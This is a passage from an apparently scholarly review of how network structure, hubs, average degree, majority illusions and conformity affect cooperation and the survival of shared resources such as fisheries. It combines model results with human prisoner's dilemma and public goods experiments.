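The population stays active only if players switch in a large enough share of cases. Otherwise it reaches a frozen state, in which every pair is stable and nothing changes. The share needed is 50 per cent at an average degree of 4, 30 per cent at 6 and 14 per cent at 12. At an average degree of 2.5 or less, the population always freezes. In simulations with 400 players who switched in 20 per cent of cases, networks with an average degree of 6 froze and those with 12 stayed active, as the formula predicts.

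In the resource model, scarcity lowers this share. When the stock is low, two hostile cooperators usually become friendly, and half of the friendly pairs of a cooperator and a defector that change do so by becoming hostile. Each of these events reduces tension in the network without changing anyone's strategy. The remaining defectors then have only defectors as friends and only cooperators as opponents. At the rates used in the main runs, they exhaust the stock if they make up at least 10 per cent of the population.

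A frozen population consists of two camps, with friendly ties inside each and hostile ties between them. Saeedian and colleagues measure polarisation as twice the share of ties that are hostile and join a cooperator to a defector. They found that polarisation was higher in depleted states than in replete ones and, to their surprise, that lower extraction rates also raised it. A possible explanation is that a fuller stock leads more users to defect, which makes the two camps more equal in size. Without a network, for example, extraction rates of 0.5 and 1.1 lead to 55 per cent cooperators, compared with 91 per cent at 0.9 and 1.9.

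### The critical average degree

The main simulations used random networks of 40, 400 and 4,000 players. A quarter of the players cooperated at the start, and $R'$ was two thirds. When ties could change, the outcome switched from depleted to replete at an average degree of about 5. The critical degree was lower with fixed ties, likely because a friendly defector can't escape pressure by falling out with a cooperator, so scarcity leads more defectors to start cooperating.

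The critical degree hardly changed between 400 and 4,000 players, but it does depend on the extraction rate, since denser networks could withstand higher rates. The value of 5 therefore applies to rates of 0.9 and 1.9, not to all rates.

Saeedian and colleagues also started runs from nine combinations of low, medium and high stocks and shares of cooperators. On random networks, the final stock depended on the average degree and not on the starting point, although runs that began with a very low stock fluctuated. The ostracism model, by contrast, shows hysteresis. The starting point did affect the fraction of cooperators in frozen populations, but the stock died out in all of them.

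### Frozen and active populations

Any finite population with changing ties eventually freezes, because chance at some point makes every pair stable. The time to freeze grew logarithmically with the number of players at an average degree of 4, but exponentially at average degrees of 12 and 16. In a large, dense network, the active state therefore lasts practically forever, and enough users keep responding to the stock to prevent its extinction.

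A stock that survives in this way is still very small. The table gives the solutions of the model's equations for a very large population at extraction rates of 0.9 and 1.9. The two rows for dense networks assume that everyone has very many ties.

| Case | Cooperators | Stock as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 90.9% | 0.9% |
| Dense network, fixed ties, half of them friendly | 91.4% | 1.4% |
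| Dense network, changing ties | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| Everyone cooperates | 100% | 10% |

Saeedian and colleagues conclude that more complex systems are less sustainable, since the stock always survives without a network but can die out on one. When the stock survives on a dense network, however, it is slightly larger than without one. Most cooperators there have friendly ties to other cooperators, which makes them slower to defect when the stock recovers.

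In the larger networks with changing ties, the stock was largest just above the critical degree and declined to a steady level as average degree rose further. Even at 2.5 per cent of capacity, a real fish population might be too small to recover. Saeedian and colleagues acknowledge that their growth equation leaves out such threshold effects.

The stock did better in small populations. With 40 players and changing ties, it rose with average degree until it reached the highest level that cooperators can maintain. This is probably because a small population soon freezes even on a dense network, and it can freeze with everyone cooperating and all ties friendly. Nobody then has an unstable tie, so nobody starts to defect when the stock recovers. Freezing preserves the current mix of strategies, so it is ideal when everyone cooperates but harmful when only 80 per cent do. These results may be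 more relevant to a fishing fleet than those for 4,000 players.

With fixed ties, small populations sometimes got stuck before all pairs were stable. For example, three mutual opponents can't all use different strategies when there are only two.

With fixed ties, simulations and equations agree that the stock shrinks gradually to zero as the average degree falls to the critical value. With changing ties, the equations predict a sudden jump, but the simulations do not clearly show one. In a run near the critical degree, the ties froze while part of the stock persisted, and Saeedian and colleagues don't know whether this was due to random fluctuations. The difference would matter to a community that is gradually losing its ties, because a jump would give little or no warning of the stock's extinction, whereas a gradual decline would give some.

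These models let people make friends or fall out but not find new contacts. *Absorbing transition in a coevolution model with node and link states* (2020) added rewiring, which lets people find new contacts, to the model of opinions. The transition between frozen and active populations remained, but the active state lasted for a time that grew in proportion to the number of players instead of exponentially. Rewiring also split the network into separate pieces at the critical point. If the same happened in a commons, the protection that dense networks offer would end much sooner.

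### The evidence that hubs favour depletion

Saeedian and colleagues present the harmful role of hubs as one of their two main results. The evidence is in an appendix, which compares random, Barabási–Albert and Watts–Strogatz networks, each with four initial shares of cooperators. All three networks had a depleted and a replete state. The critical average degree was highest for the Barabási–Albert networks, which have hubs, and lowest for the Watts–Strogatz networks, in which degrees are nearly equal. They describe the link between the critical average degree and inequality in degree as slight.

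However, at the same average degree, a network with hubs also has many more players with few ties, because the hubs account for so many of the ties. The table gives the share of players with 3 ties or fewer in large networks with an average degree of 6.

| Network | Players with 3 ties or fewer | Critical average degree |
|---|---|---|
| Watts–Strogatz (5% of ties moved) | Almost none | Lowest |
| Random | 15% | Middle |
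| Barabási–Albert | 40% | Highest |

The order is the same in both columns. Players with few ties are most likely to have only stable ties and stop responding to the resource, which may explain why networks with hubs need a higher average degree. Saeedian and colleagues did not test this interpretation.

The model's rules also give hubs no obvious way to cause depletion themselves. A hub that switches disrupts all its other ties at once, which should keep a network active. Hubs can't spread defection by earning more, since players don't compare earnings, or by misleading others about the resource, since everyone knows its true state. But a few active hubs would not save the stock if most of the players with few ties had already frozen as defectors, because each player counts equally in total extraction.

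Comparing networks matched by both average degree and the number of ties their least-connected players have would help to separate these explanations. So would recording which players still defect at the end, since the published results give only averages over the whole population.

Hubs have a different role when players move between places. *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (Roy, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) models a public goods game in which cooperators and defectors spread through a network at different speeds. When defectors spread faster, cooperators can form local clusters even in conditions that otherwise favour defectors. Each place is coupled to the rest of the network in proportion to its degree, and the strength of this coupling determines whether defectors or cooperators dominate there. Not all hubs become cooperative, because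 the same conditions allow more than one stable outcome. Together with the model of friendly and hostile ties, this suggests that a hub's effect depends on what travels along its ties.

### Shared goals on the same kind of resource

Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game*, used the same equation for the stock but let players compare payoffs. Each player's income is their extraction rate multiplied by the size of the stock. A random player looks at a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's strategy with probability

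$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{2}\cdot\frac{U_{\text{neighbour}} - U_{\text{own}}}{\Delta U_{\max}}$$

where $U$ is income and $\Delta U_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in income. Without a network, this leads to the same equation as the harvesting game with high and low rates.

The sign of $w$ represents what players are trying to achieve. If it is positive, they tend to copy whoever currently earns more, who is always a defector, so cooperation declines and the stock dies out. If it is negative, they tend to copy the neighbour who takes less, as people might if they shared the goal of keeping the resource. Everyone can then end up cooperating, with the stock at its highest sustainable level.

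Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues also calculated how $w$ should change over time to maximise the players' total income. The best value depends partly on how far ahead the players plan. If they plan only one step ahead, they should defect, and the stock is soon gone. If they plan for a game of intermediate length, they should cooperate first and defect later, which reduces the stock without destroying it. In a long game, they should cooperate until just before the end.

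The simulations had 20 or 200 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Cooperators extracted at a rate of 0.7 and defectors at 1.1, so the stock could recover only if more than 25 per cent of players cooperated. The players were connected in chains, trees, Barabási–Albert networks, small-world networks or a fully connected network.

| Network | Players pursue immediate income ($w = 1$) | Players share a goal ($w = -1$) |
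|---|---|---|
| Chains and trees | More cooperation than without a network | Less cooperation than without a network |
| Barabási–Albert and small-world, 200 players | Almost the same as without a network | Almost the same as without a network |

The sparse networks probably have this effect because a player changes strategy only after meeting someone who behaves differently. If 10 cooperators and 10 defectors are all connected to one another, 100 of the 190 ties join a cooperator to a defector. If they form a chain with the cooperators at one end, only 1 of the 19 ties does, so change is slow in either direction. Cooperators in the chain earn no more than cooperators elsewhere, since everyone harvests the same stock, but fewer of them meet a defector.

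The results provide little evidence about hubs. Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues report a connectivity of 0.1 or 0.2 for their Barabási–Albert networks. If this is the share of possible ties that exist, players in the networks of 200 had about 20 or 40 ties each on average. Networks this dense behave much like a well-mixed population, with or without hubs.

The effect of average degree is clearer. In both models, having few ties makes players less likely to change what they do, which helps to explain why sparse networks harm the resource in one model and can protect it in the other. Having few ties is harmful when change would save the stock, as when users respond to scarcity or share a goal, and helpful when change would destroy it, as when users copy whoever earns the most.

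## Hubs as a source of misleading information

Users in the model of friendly and hostile ties know exactly how much of the resource is left, but real users often have to judge this from what the people around them do. Hubs have many contacts, so many people's judgements depend on the same few players.

### The majority illusion

In a hypothetical fleet of 15 skippers, three are hubs who are each in touch with all twelve ordinary skippers. Each ordinary skipper is in touch with the three hubs and one other ordinary skipper. If the three hubs overfish and everyone else holds back, only a fifth of the fleet overfishes, yet each ordinary skipper sees three of his four contacts overfishing.

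Now suppose that three ordinary skippers who aren't in touch with each other overfish instead. Each hub sees three overfishers among its twelve contacts, and nobody else sees more than one among their four. The network and the number of overfishers are the same, but nobody thinks that overfishing is the norm.

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, gave this effect its name. It follows from the friendship paradox, the fact that people's contacts have more contacts than they do, on average. If a fraction $y$ of players defect, the probability of finding a defector at a randomly chosen end of a random tie is

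$$y\,\frac{\langle k \rangle_D}{\langle k \rangle}$$

where $\langle k \rangle_D$ is the average degree of defectors and $\langle k \rangle$ that of all players. In the fleet with overfishing hubs, this is $0.2 \times 12/5.6$, or 43 per cent. The ordinary skippers see an even higher share, 75 per cent, because the hubs' ties all lead to them. If defectors had the same average degree as everyone else, the formula would give the true share.

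Lerman and colleagues simulated scale-free networks of 10,000 players in which 5 per cent had some trait. When mainly hubs had the trait, as many as 60 to 80 per cent of players could see it in most of their contacts. Those networks had larger hubs than a Barabási–Albert network. With hubs of roughly Barabási–Albert size, the illusion that the trait was common was weaker but could still affect a substantial share of players. It was strongest when hubs were tied mostly to poorly connected players, as in the fleet, and much weaker on random networks. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes a real karate club with 34 members. If eight well-placed members share a trait, all but two of the others see it in at least half of their friends.

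Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) proved in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* that if behaviour is unrelated to degree, the probability that most players are under the illusion tends to zero as the network grows, even if the network has hubs. If behaviour does depend on degree, the probability still tends to zero on random networks, but it can tend to one on a type of scale-free network. The illusion therefore matters for a commons only if something makes hubs behave differently from everyone else.

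### Users who see only their contacts

Schrama, Tilman and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Majority illusion drives the spontaneous emergence of alternative states*, found that such a difference can arise by itself. They simulated 1,000 users on Barabási–Albert networks, each of whom extracts with either low or high effort. If $z$ is the share of users with low effort, the state of the resource $n$, between 0 and 1, changes at each step by

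$$\frac{\epsilon}{N}(z - n)$$

where $N$ is the number of users and $\epsilon = 0.25$ sets the speed. The resource therefore moves towards $z$. If 30 per cent of users hold back, it settles at 0.3.

With the payoffs that Schrama and colleagues chose, low effort earns more than high effort by

$$0.3 - 0.25z - 0.75n$$

Users do best by going against the majority, because low effort earns more when the resource is poor and most others overuse it, and high effort earns more when the resource is rich and most others hold back. If all users knew $z$ and $n$, the two effort levels would earn the same at $z = n = 0.3$, a point Schrama and colleagues call the full-information equilibrium.

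But users in the model know neither number. Each keeps a record of their contacts' latest choices and uses the share who chose low effort in place of $z$. They also estimate the state of the resource from this share, using the equation above, without observing the resource. To predict what others will do next, users choose among four simple forecasting rules, such as extending the latest trend or betting that it will reverse, and they tend to switch to the rule with the smallest recent errors. They usually choose the effort level that seems to have the higher payoff, and users with many contacts do so more consistently. If one option's payoff seems higher by 0.01, a user with 250 contacts picks it 83 per cent of the time and a user with 9 contacts 57 per cent.

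Once behaviour has settled, all four rules predict that the share of a user's contacts who hold back, $q$, will stay the same, and the user's estimate of the resource also equals $q$. The payoff from low effort therefore seems higher than the payoff from high effort by $0.3 - q$, so users hold back if fewer than 30 per cent of their contacts do, and otherwise overuse the resource.

### How overuse by hubs can preserve the resource

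Under this rule, and without randomness in users' choices, the fleet of 15 has two stable outcomes. If the hubs overfish, each ordinary skipper sees only one contact in four holding back, so he holds back. The hubs see all twelve of their contacts holding back, so they keep overfishing. If the hubs hold back, each ordinary skipper sees three contacts in four holding back, so he overfishes. The hubs see all their contacts overfishing, so they keep holding back.

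The table shows the state of the resource and the true payoffs in each case. Payoffs are relative to what a user earns from high effort on a depleted resource when everyone else overuses it too.

| Outcome | State of the resource | Low effort earns | High effort earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hubs overfish, twelve others hold back | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Full information | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Three hubs hold back, twelve others overfish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

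In both outcomes without full information, the ordinary skippers make the wrong choice for themselves. When the hubs overfish, an ordinary skipper holds back because he believes the stock is poor, although it is rich and he would earn more by overfishing too. His mistake keeps the stock abundant, and every skipper earns at least twice as much as with full information. When the hubs hold back, he believes the stock is rich and helps deplete it. Neighbours here do the opposite of what the hubs do, whereas they copy a successful hub in the two-player games where hubs spread cooperation.

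The simulations by Schrama and colleagues also ended in one of two ways. In each of 100 runs, the resource first approached the full-information level. It then settled above that level in about 65 per cent of runs and below it in about 35 per cent. The runs had identical settings and differed only in chance events and the exact network. With 100 runs, sampling error alone could shift these percentages by nearly ten points.

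The split begins when the two effort levels seem to give similar payoffs. Small random differences then determine whether most hubs choose high or low effort. Poorly connected users respond by choosing the opposite, which gives the hubs a reason to continue. The pattern therefore persists until the end of the run.

The abundant outcome is more common because the full-information level is low. At 0.3, about 70 per cent of users are extracting with high effort when the split begins, so most of the hubs are probably among them. Schrama and colleagues report that the starting state of the resource and the initial share of users with low effort make no difference, and conclude that a lower full-information level would make the abundant outcome even more common.

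### More unequal degrees, wider gaps

Schrama and colleagues varied how skewed the degrees were by changing the number of ties each new node forms as the network grows, and ran 30 simulations at each level. Networks with nearly equal degrees, such as random networks, produced no split. The gap between the two outcomes widened as degrees became more skewed.

In the most extreme example described, the network starts with 950 users who have no ties, and 50 newcomers then form 950 ties each. The newcomers become hubs, and each original user ends up with about 50 contacts, all of them hubs. Under the 30 per cent rule, the resource would settle at about 0.95 if the hubs overused it and at about 0.05 if they held back.

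This way of varying skewness also changes the average degree, which is about 375 in the main simulations and about 95 in the extreme example, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of skewness and average degree. It also provides little evidence about sparse networks. In the main simulations, the average user sees what more than a third of the population is doing, whereas skippers in Northumberland shared information with only one to three others on average. Schrama and colleagues acknowledge that the Barabási–Albert network is an extreme case and that real networks of resource users may have clusters or communities.

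### When hubs take as much as they seem to

In the model described so far, a hub's harvest affects the resource no more than anyone else's. Schrama and colleagues also let a user's impact vary in proportion to $k^{\nu}$, where $k$ is the user's number of ties. At $\nu = 0$ everyone has the same impact, and at $\nu = 1$ a user with three times as many ties has three times the impact.

In the fleet, each hub has three times as many ties as an ordinary skipper, so at $\nu = 1$ the three hubs together account for 43 per cent of the total impact, up from 20 per cent. If everyone fishes as before, the stock settles at 0.57 instead of 0.8 when the hubs overfish, and at 0.43 instead of 0.2 when they hold back. The gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 0.6 to 0.14.

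At $\nu = 1$, impact matches visibility. The state of the resource then equals the share of low-effort users found at the ends of random ties, so what users see is accurate on average, though not for every user. In the fleet, hubs still make up three quarters of an ordinary skipper's contacts but have less than half of the impact, so a gap remains. In the larger networks of Schrama and colleagues, the gap closed once $\nu$ reached a critical value, and the resource settled at the full-information level.

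A fishing company with many boats may be both highly visible and responsible for much of the catch, so its behaviour is a fairly good guide to the state of the stock, while that of a popular skipper with one small boat is a poor one. Schrama and colleagues suggest that managers make the actions of the biggest extractors more visible or give all users full information.

In this model, however, better information removes the abundant outcome along with the scarce one. In about two thirds of the runs, accurate information would have left the resource in a worse state. Schrama and colleagues still advise against exploiting the illusion, since withholding information raises ethical concerns and can erode trust in resource managers.

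### What if users could see the resource?

The model assumes that users judge the resource only by what their contacts do, but a lobster skipper also knows how many lobsters are in his own pots. Under the payoff formula, if users knew the true state $n$ and misjudged only the behaviour of others, low effort would seem to have a higher payoff, by $0.3 - 0.25q - 0.75n$.

Above $n = 0.4$ this is negative whatever a user's contacts do, so everyone would choose high effort and the resource would decline. Below about 0.07 it is always positive, so the resource would recover. The resource could therefore settle only between these two levels. In the fleet, the abundant outcome at 0.8 would disappear, but the scarce one at 0.2 would remain, because ordinary skippers would still overestimate how many others were choosing low effort. Users who can observe the resource might therefore lose the benefit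 of the illusion while still suffering some of its harm.

### What if players copied the majority?

The results of Schrama and colleagues also depend on payoffs that reward going against the majority. People often follow what most others seem to be doing instead. Schrama and colleagues do not simulate this case, but they expect that hubs who visibly overuse a resource could then erode trust and cooperation, while hubs who hold back could strengthen norms.

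*The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (Jackson, 2016) gives an example in which twelve people choose between two styles. The four most popular people prefer one style, and the remaining eight prefer the other. Everyone then switches to whichever style most of their contacts have chosen. The popular four are connected to each other, so most of their contacts share their style and they keep it. The others switch, until all twelve have adopted the style that only four preferred. With complete information, everyone would have chosen the style that the eight preferred. If the styles were overfishing and restraint, four popular overfishers could lead the whole group to overfish.

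Jackson also describes an experiment by Kearns and colleagues in which groups of 36 people earned money only if they all agreed on one of two colours within a minute. In 27 runs, a well-connected minority earned more from one colour and the majority earned more from the other. The groups agreed in 24 of these runs, always on the minority's colour. Jackson finds that when people instead benefit from doing the opposite of others, they overestimate how much their peers free-ride. Schrama and colleagues find that poorly connected users make the same mistake in the abundant outcome.

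Hubs can lead conformists only if they don't first copy the majority themselves. In the fleet of 15, the hubs have no ties to each other, so an overfishing hub who copied the majority would see twelve skippers holding back and do the same.

Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, observed hubs following their neighbours in this way. They simulated the prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players who usually copied neighbours with higher payoffs but sometimes copied the local majority. On Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 8, every run with conformity ended in full cooperation or full defection. In one run, the biggest hub began as a cooperator, but many of its neighbours soon defected, and after about 100 rounds it did too. When at least a fifth of copying was conformist, cooperators did no better on these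 networks than on rings.

On the scale-free networks, conformity could help cooperators who started in the majority but harmed those who started in the minority. Moving the initial share of cooperators from 45 to 55 per cent could change the outcome completely. On rings, conformity helped cooperators even when they started in the minority, because it made their clusters more stable.

Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, varied which players conformed. Compared with choosing conformists at random, cooperation was higher when they were mainly poorly connected players and lower when they were mainly hubs. Hubs that seek higher payoffs can discover that cooperating yields more in a cooperative neighbourhood, and the conformists around them then follow. They found this even when they averaged payoffs over ties.

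Conformity can also make the outcome a matter of chance. In Schrama and colleagues' *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, every run with conformity on a scale-free network ended with all players cooperating or all defecting. When conformity was strong and the multiplier was 3 or more, about half of the runs ended in cooperation, and raising the multiplier further made little difference.

None of these conformity models includes a resource. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* adds one and shows that conformity, which moves players towards the more common behaviour, can deplete a stock that would otherwise survive. At extraction rates of 0.7 and 1.1, the stock survives under conformity only if more than half of the players cooperate at the start, instead of the usual 25 per cent. A population that starts with 40 per cent cooperators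 therefore loses its cooperators and then depletes the stock.

Barabási–Albert networks gave similar results in that model, but its players respond to the true majority in the whole population, so hubs can't mislead them about what most players are doing. If players responded to the majority among their contacts, a few overfishing hubs could make a cooperative majority look like a minority. Conformity might then deplete the stock even if well over half of its users initially cooperated, unless the hubs conformed first.

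## Evidence from human experiments and real commons

Models of how hubs and average degree affect cooperation disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people decide. In some, players copy whoever earns more, while in others they follow the majority or react to the state of the resource. Researchers can test these assumptions by paying volunteers to play on a network. Most of these experiments use a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, so they are better evidence about the fraction of people who cooperate than about whether a resource survives.

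### A test of hubs with 1,229 players

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 1,229 students from 42 secondary schools in Aragón, Spain, played a prisoner's dilemma over the internet in December 2011. Of these, 625 played on a square grid, where everyone had 4 neighbours, and 604 played on a network with hubs, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, players chose one action towards all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and players earned nothing otherwise. Santos and Pacheco simulated the same game. When the temptation to defect is 10/7 (about 1.43), as in the experiment, simulated cooperators dominate scale-free networks and almost die out on regular ones.

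The students behaved alike on both networks. About 60 per cent cooperated at first, but the share soon fell to 40 per cent and settled near 30 per cent by the end of the 51 rounds. When the researchers then gave every player new neighbours in each round, cooperation was low from the start. The number of neighbours made no significant difference to how often a player cooperated, but the evidence for this is weak because there were so few hubs. The distribution of ties implies that only about 17 players had ten or more neighbours.

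The design also removed one way hubs could have raised cooperation. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per tie, so that nobody could guess how many contacts a neighbour had. As in the simulations with averaged payoffs, players therefore could not copy hubs for their large total income. The experiment shows that hubs do not raise cooperation under these conditions, but it did not test what happens when everyone can see the hubs' total earnings.

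### Responding to what neighbours do

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that players' next choices did not detectably depend on the payoffs they could see, measured as the largest difference in payoff per tie between cooperators and defectors nearby. Their choices depended on what they and their neighbours had done in the previous round. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Players who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and perhaps less. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had already reported this pattern in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* and named it "moody conditional cooperation".

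This behaviour can make the level of cooperation independent of the network. Suppose everyone cooperates with probability $0.2 + 0.3f$, where $f$ is the fraction of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. If 29 per cent of players cooperate, then on average 29 per cent of a player's neighbours cooperate, whether the player has 2 neighbours or 16, and the player then cooperates with an average probability of about 0.29. The population can stay at this level on any network. The rule that people follow is more complicated, but *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulates a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators and finds the same level of cooperation on very different networks.

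The argument fails if people respond to the number of cooperating neighbours instead of the fraction. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) uses rules measured in an experiment to calculate what would follow in each case. If people respond to the number, the approximate share of cooperators at an average degree of $\langle k \rangle$ is

$$0.306 + 0.0059\,\langle k \rangle$$

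This gives 33 per cent with 4 neighbours, 36 per cent with 10 and 42 per cent with 20. If people respond to the fraction, the share is about 35 per cent whatever the average degree. In either case, having more neighbours would never harm cooperation and could slightly help it, contrary to the rule that $b/c$ must exceed $k$. Cooperation among the Spanish students showed no trend with degree, which fits a response to the fraction better, but this is uncertain because there were few hubs.

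### Do people copy the most successful neighbour?

Grujić and colleagues modelled their experiment on the simulations of Nowak and May. They placed 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 grid, where each played with the eight surrounding players for the same relative payoffs as the Spanish students. More than half cooperated in the first round, but after about 25 rounds the share had fallen to around 20 per cent. In their simulations on the same grid, where players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, the population always ended with almost no cooperators or almost no defectors.

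In an experiment by Grujić and colleagues, volunteers matched what their best-paid neighbour had done no more often than chance would produce. More than 70 per cent of their choices did match, but with only two options, matches are common even if nobody is copying. To estimate the chance rate, the researchers moved the players to random positions a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of choices, and counted the matches again. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody claimed to have imitated the best neighbour.

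In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues found more evidence of copying. Their 400 students played 25 rounds in groups of 16, and each student had four neighbours on a small grid. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in 10 they changed every round. At first, about 62 per cent of choices were consistent with copying the best performer. Players were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy the more that neighbour earned. Payoffs influenced players strongly enough that results derived for weak selection might not apply.

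The two findings may be compatible. A cooperator whose neighbours mostly defect earns much less than the defectors. In this situation, a player who imitates success and a player who cooperates only when others do would both switch to defection. The 62 per cent is also lower than the share that Grujić and colleagues attributed to chance, although the two experiments had different payoffs and numbers of neighbours.

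Traulsen and colleagues also found that people often changed strategy for no obvious reason. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. Clusters of cooperators can't last long when more than a quarter of their members defect spontaneously in each round. So cooperation fell from about 70 per cent at about the same rate whether or not people's neighbours changed. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the individual decisions behind these results and concluded that the way people changed strategy did not promote cooperation on a network.

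### When fixed neighbours did help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had mostly used games and networks in which theory does not predict cooperation. They arranged players in a ring, each tied to the nearest one, two or three players on each side. Cooperators gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60, so $b/c$ was 2, 4 or 6.

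Their first experiment had 109 students at Yale University, in sessions of about eight, who played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and $b/c = 6$. Cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours and declined when their positions changed every round. The second had 1,163 online participants, in sessions of about 24, who played 15 rounds under every combination of $b/c$ and number of neighbours, $k$. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game where $b/c$ exceeded $k$, and kept declining where $b/c$ was equal to or lower than $k$. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for $b/c$ itself, so higher $b/c$ alone did not explain it.

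Clusters of cooperators formed only in games where $b/c$ exceeded $k$. Defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators in those games, but they did in the others. Shuffling the players' positions removed the clusters, and cooperation then declined even though the payoffs and number of neighbours stayed the same.

The table compares the designs. For the games with payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, it gives the ratio that Rand and colleagues calculate from an extended version of the rule.

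| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours each | $b/c$ or equivalent | Did fixed neighbours help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | Only at first |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | Only at first |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 604 | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Only at first |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
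| Rand and colleagues, online, $b/c > k$ | About 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes |

The first two experiments fell short of the threshold. Traulsen and colleagues' experiment missed it by more than appears in the table, because the finite-population formula gives a threshold of 7 for 16 players with four neighbours each. But the experiment in Aragón met the threshold on both networks and still did not produce stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that it included only one network of each kind, and that secondary school students may experiment more than older players. Both objections are reasonable, but nobody has shown that either explains the result. Showing payoffs per tie can't explain the result on the grid either, because everyone there had the same number of ties.

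Spontaneous switching between strategies may explain part of the difference, because it raises the $b/c$ ratio that cooperators need. In the online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when $b/c$ exceeded $k$, and 14.1 per cent of the time when it did not. Both rates are well below the 28 per cent that Traulsen and colleagues measured. According to Rand and colleagues, a switching rate of 5.1 per cent raises the threshold to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. In their games where $b/c$ exceeded $k$, the ratio was still above the threshold for that number of neighbours.

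Players seem to switch less often when cooperation has a higher payoff, so their switching is not purely random. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) bases its explanation of the conflicting experiments on this pattern. People learn from their own experience as well as from their neighbours, and payoffs influence what they try.

### What the threshold experiment supports

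The result agrees with the rule that $b/c$ must exceed $k$, but that rule assumes death–birth updating, and the players may not have behaved that way. They knew their own earnings and could keep their strategy, which is closer to imitation updating, where the threshold is at least $k + 2$. Only the games with two neighbours and $b/c = 6$ exceeded this minimum. The games with two neighbours and $b/c = 4$, and those with four neighbours and $b/c = 6$, equalled it.

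Rand and colleagues suggest another explanation. When $b/c$ exceeds $k$, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. For example, if $b/c = 4$, cooperating with two neighbours costs 20 points, and one cooperating neighbour provides 40. With six neighbours, cooperating costs 60 points, so a player needs two cooperating neighbours to avoid a loss. If people keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it, cooperation would depend on the same threshold without anyone copying their neighbours.

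Whether people are avoiding losses or copying successful neighbours matters for larger networks and real commons. If they only want to avoid a loss, their choices depend on how much they give up and how many neighbours return it. If they copy successful neighbours, their choices also depend on the strategies of people further away, which affect the neighbours' earnings. The experiment used only rings in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, so it supports the idea that having fewer neighbours can help cooperation, but does not test the effect of hubs.

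Fixed networks do not reliably sustain cooperation, even in similar settings. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation on fixed networks fell from 69.5 to 42.8 per cent over 15 rounds. It fell less, to 57.0 per cent, when the researchers gave players random recommendations about changing their ties. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when players could change their ties often, but not when they could do so only rarely. Players dropped defectors and formed ties with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. A skipper can likewise stop sharing information with someone who overfishes, but most models of fixed networks leave out this option.

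### How far cooperation spreads

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) gave every player five neighbours and varied only how those neighbours were connected to each other. Each network had 24 players, recruited online, who could contribute up to 10 points to a public good in each of ten rounds. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with everyone connected within each group, to random connections among all the players. Across 23 games on five networks, average contributions fell in much the same way, and the differences between networks were not significant.

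Suri and Watts then replaced four of the players with computer programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more when a neighbour always gave everything and less when a neighbour always gave nothing, so they were conditional cooperators. Ties between a person's neighbours made contributions more alike but not higher, because people in a close-knit group can match each other's low contributions as easily as high ones.

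In a third set of games, Suri and Watts placed the generous programs next to each other, so that some people had two of them as neighbours. These people contributed more than those with none but less than those with one, apparently because the extra generosity tempted them to free-ride. People two steps away contributed slightly less than players in the same positions in games without programs. A cooperating hub might therefore influence its many direct contacts without spreading cooperation to the rest of the network. This is an extrapolation, since the networks had no hubs and the equivalent $b/c$ was 2.67, well below the five neighbours each player had.

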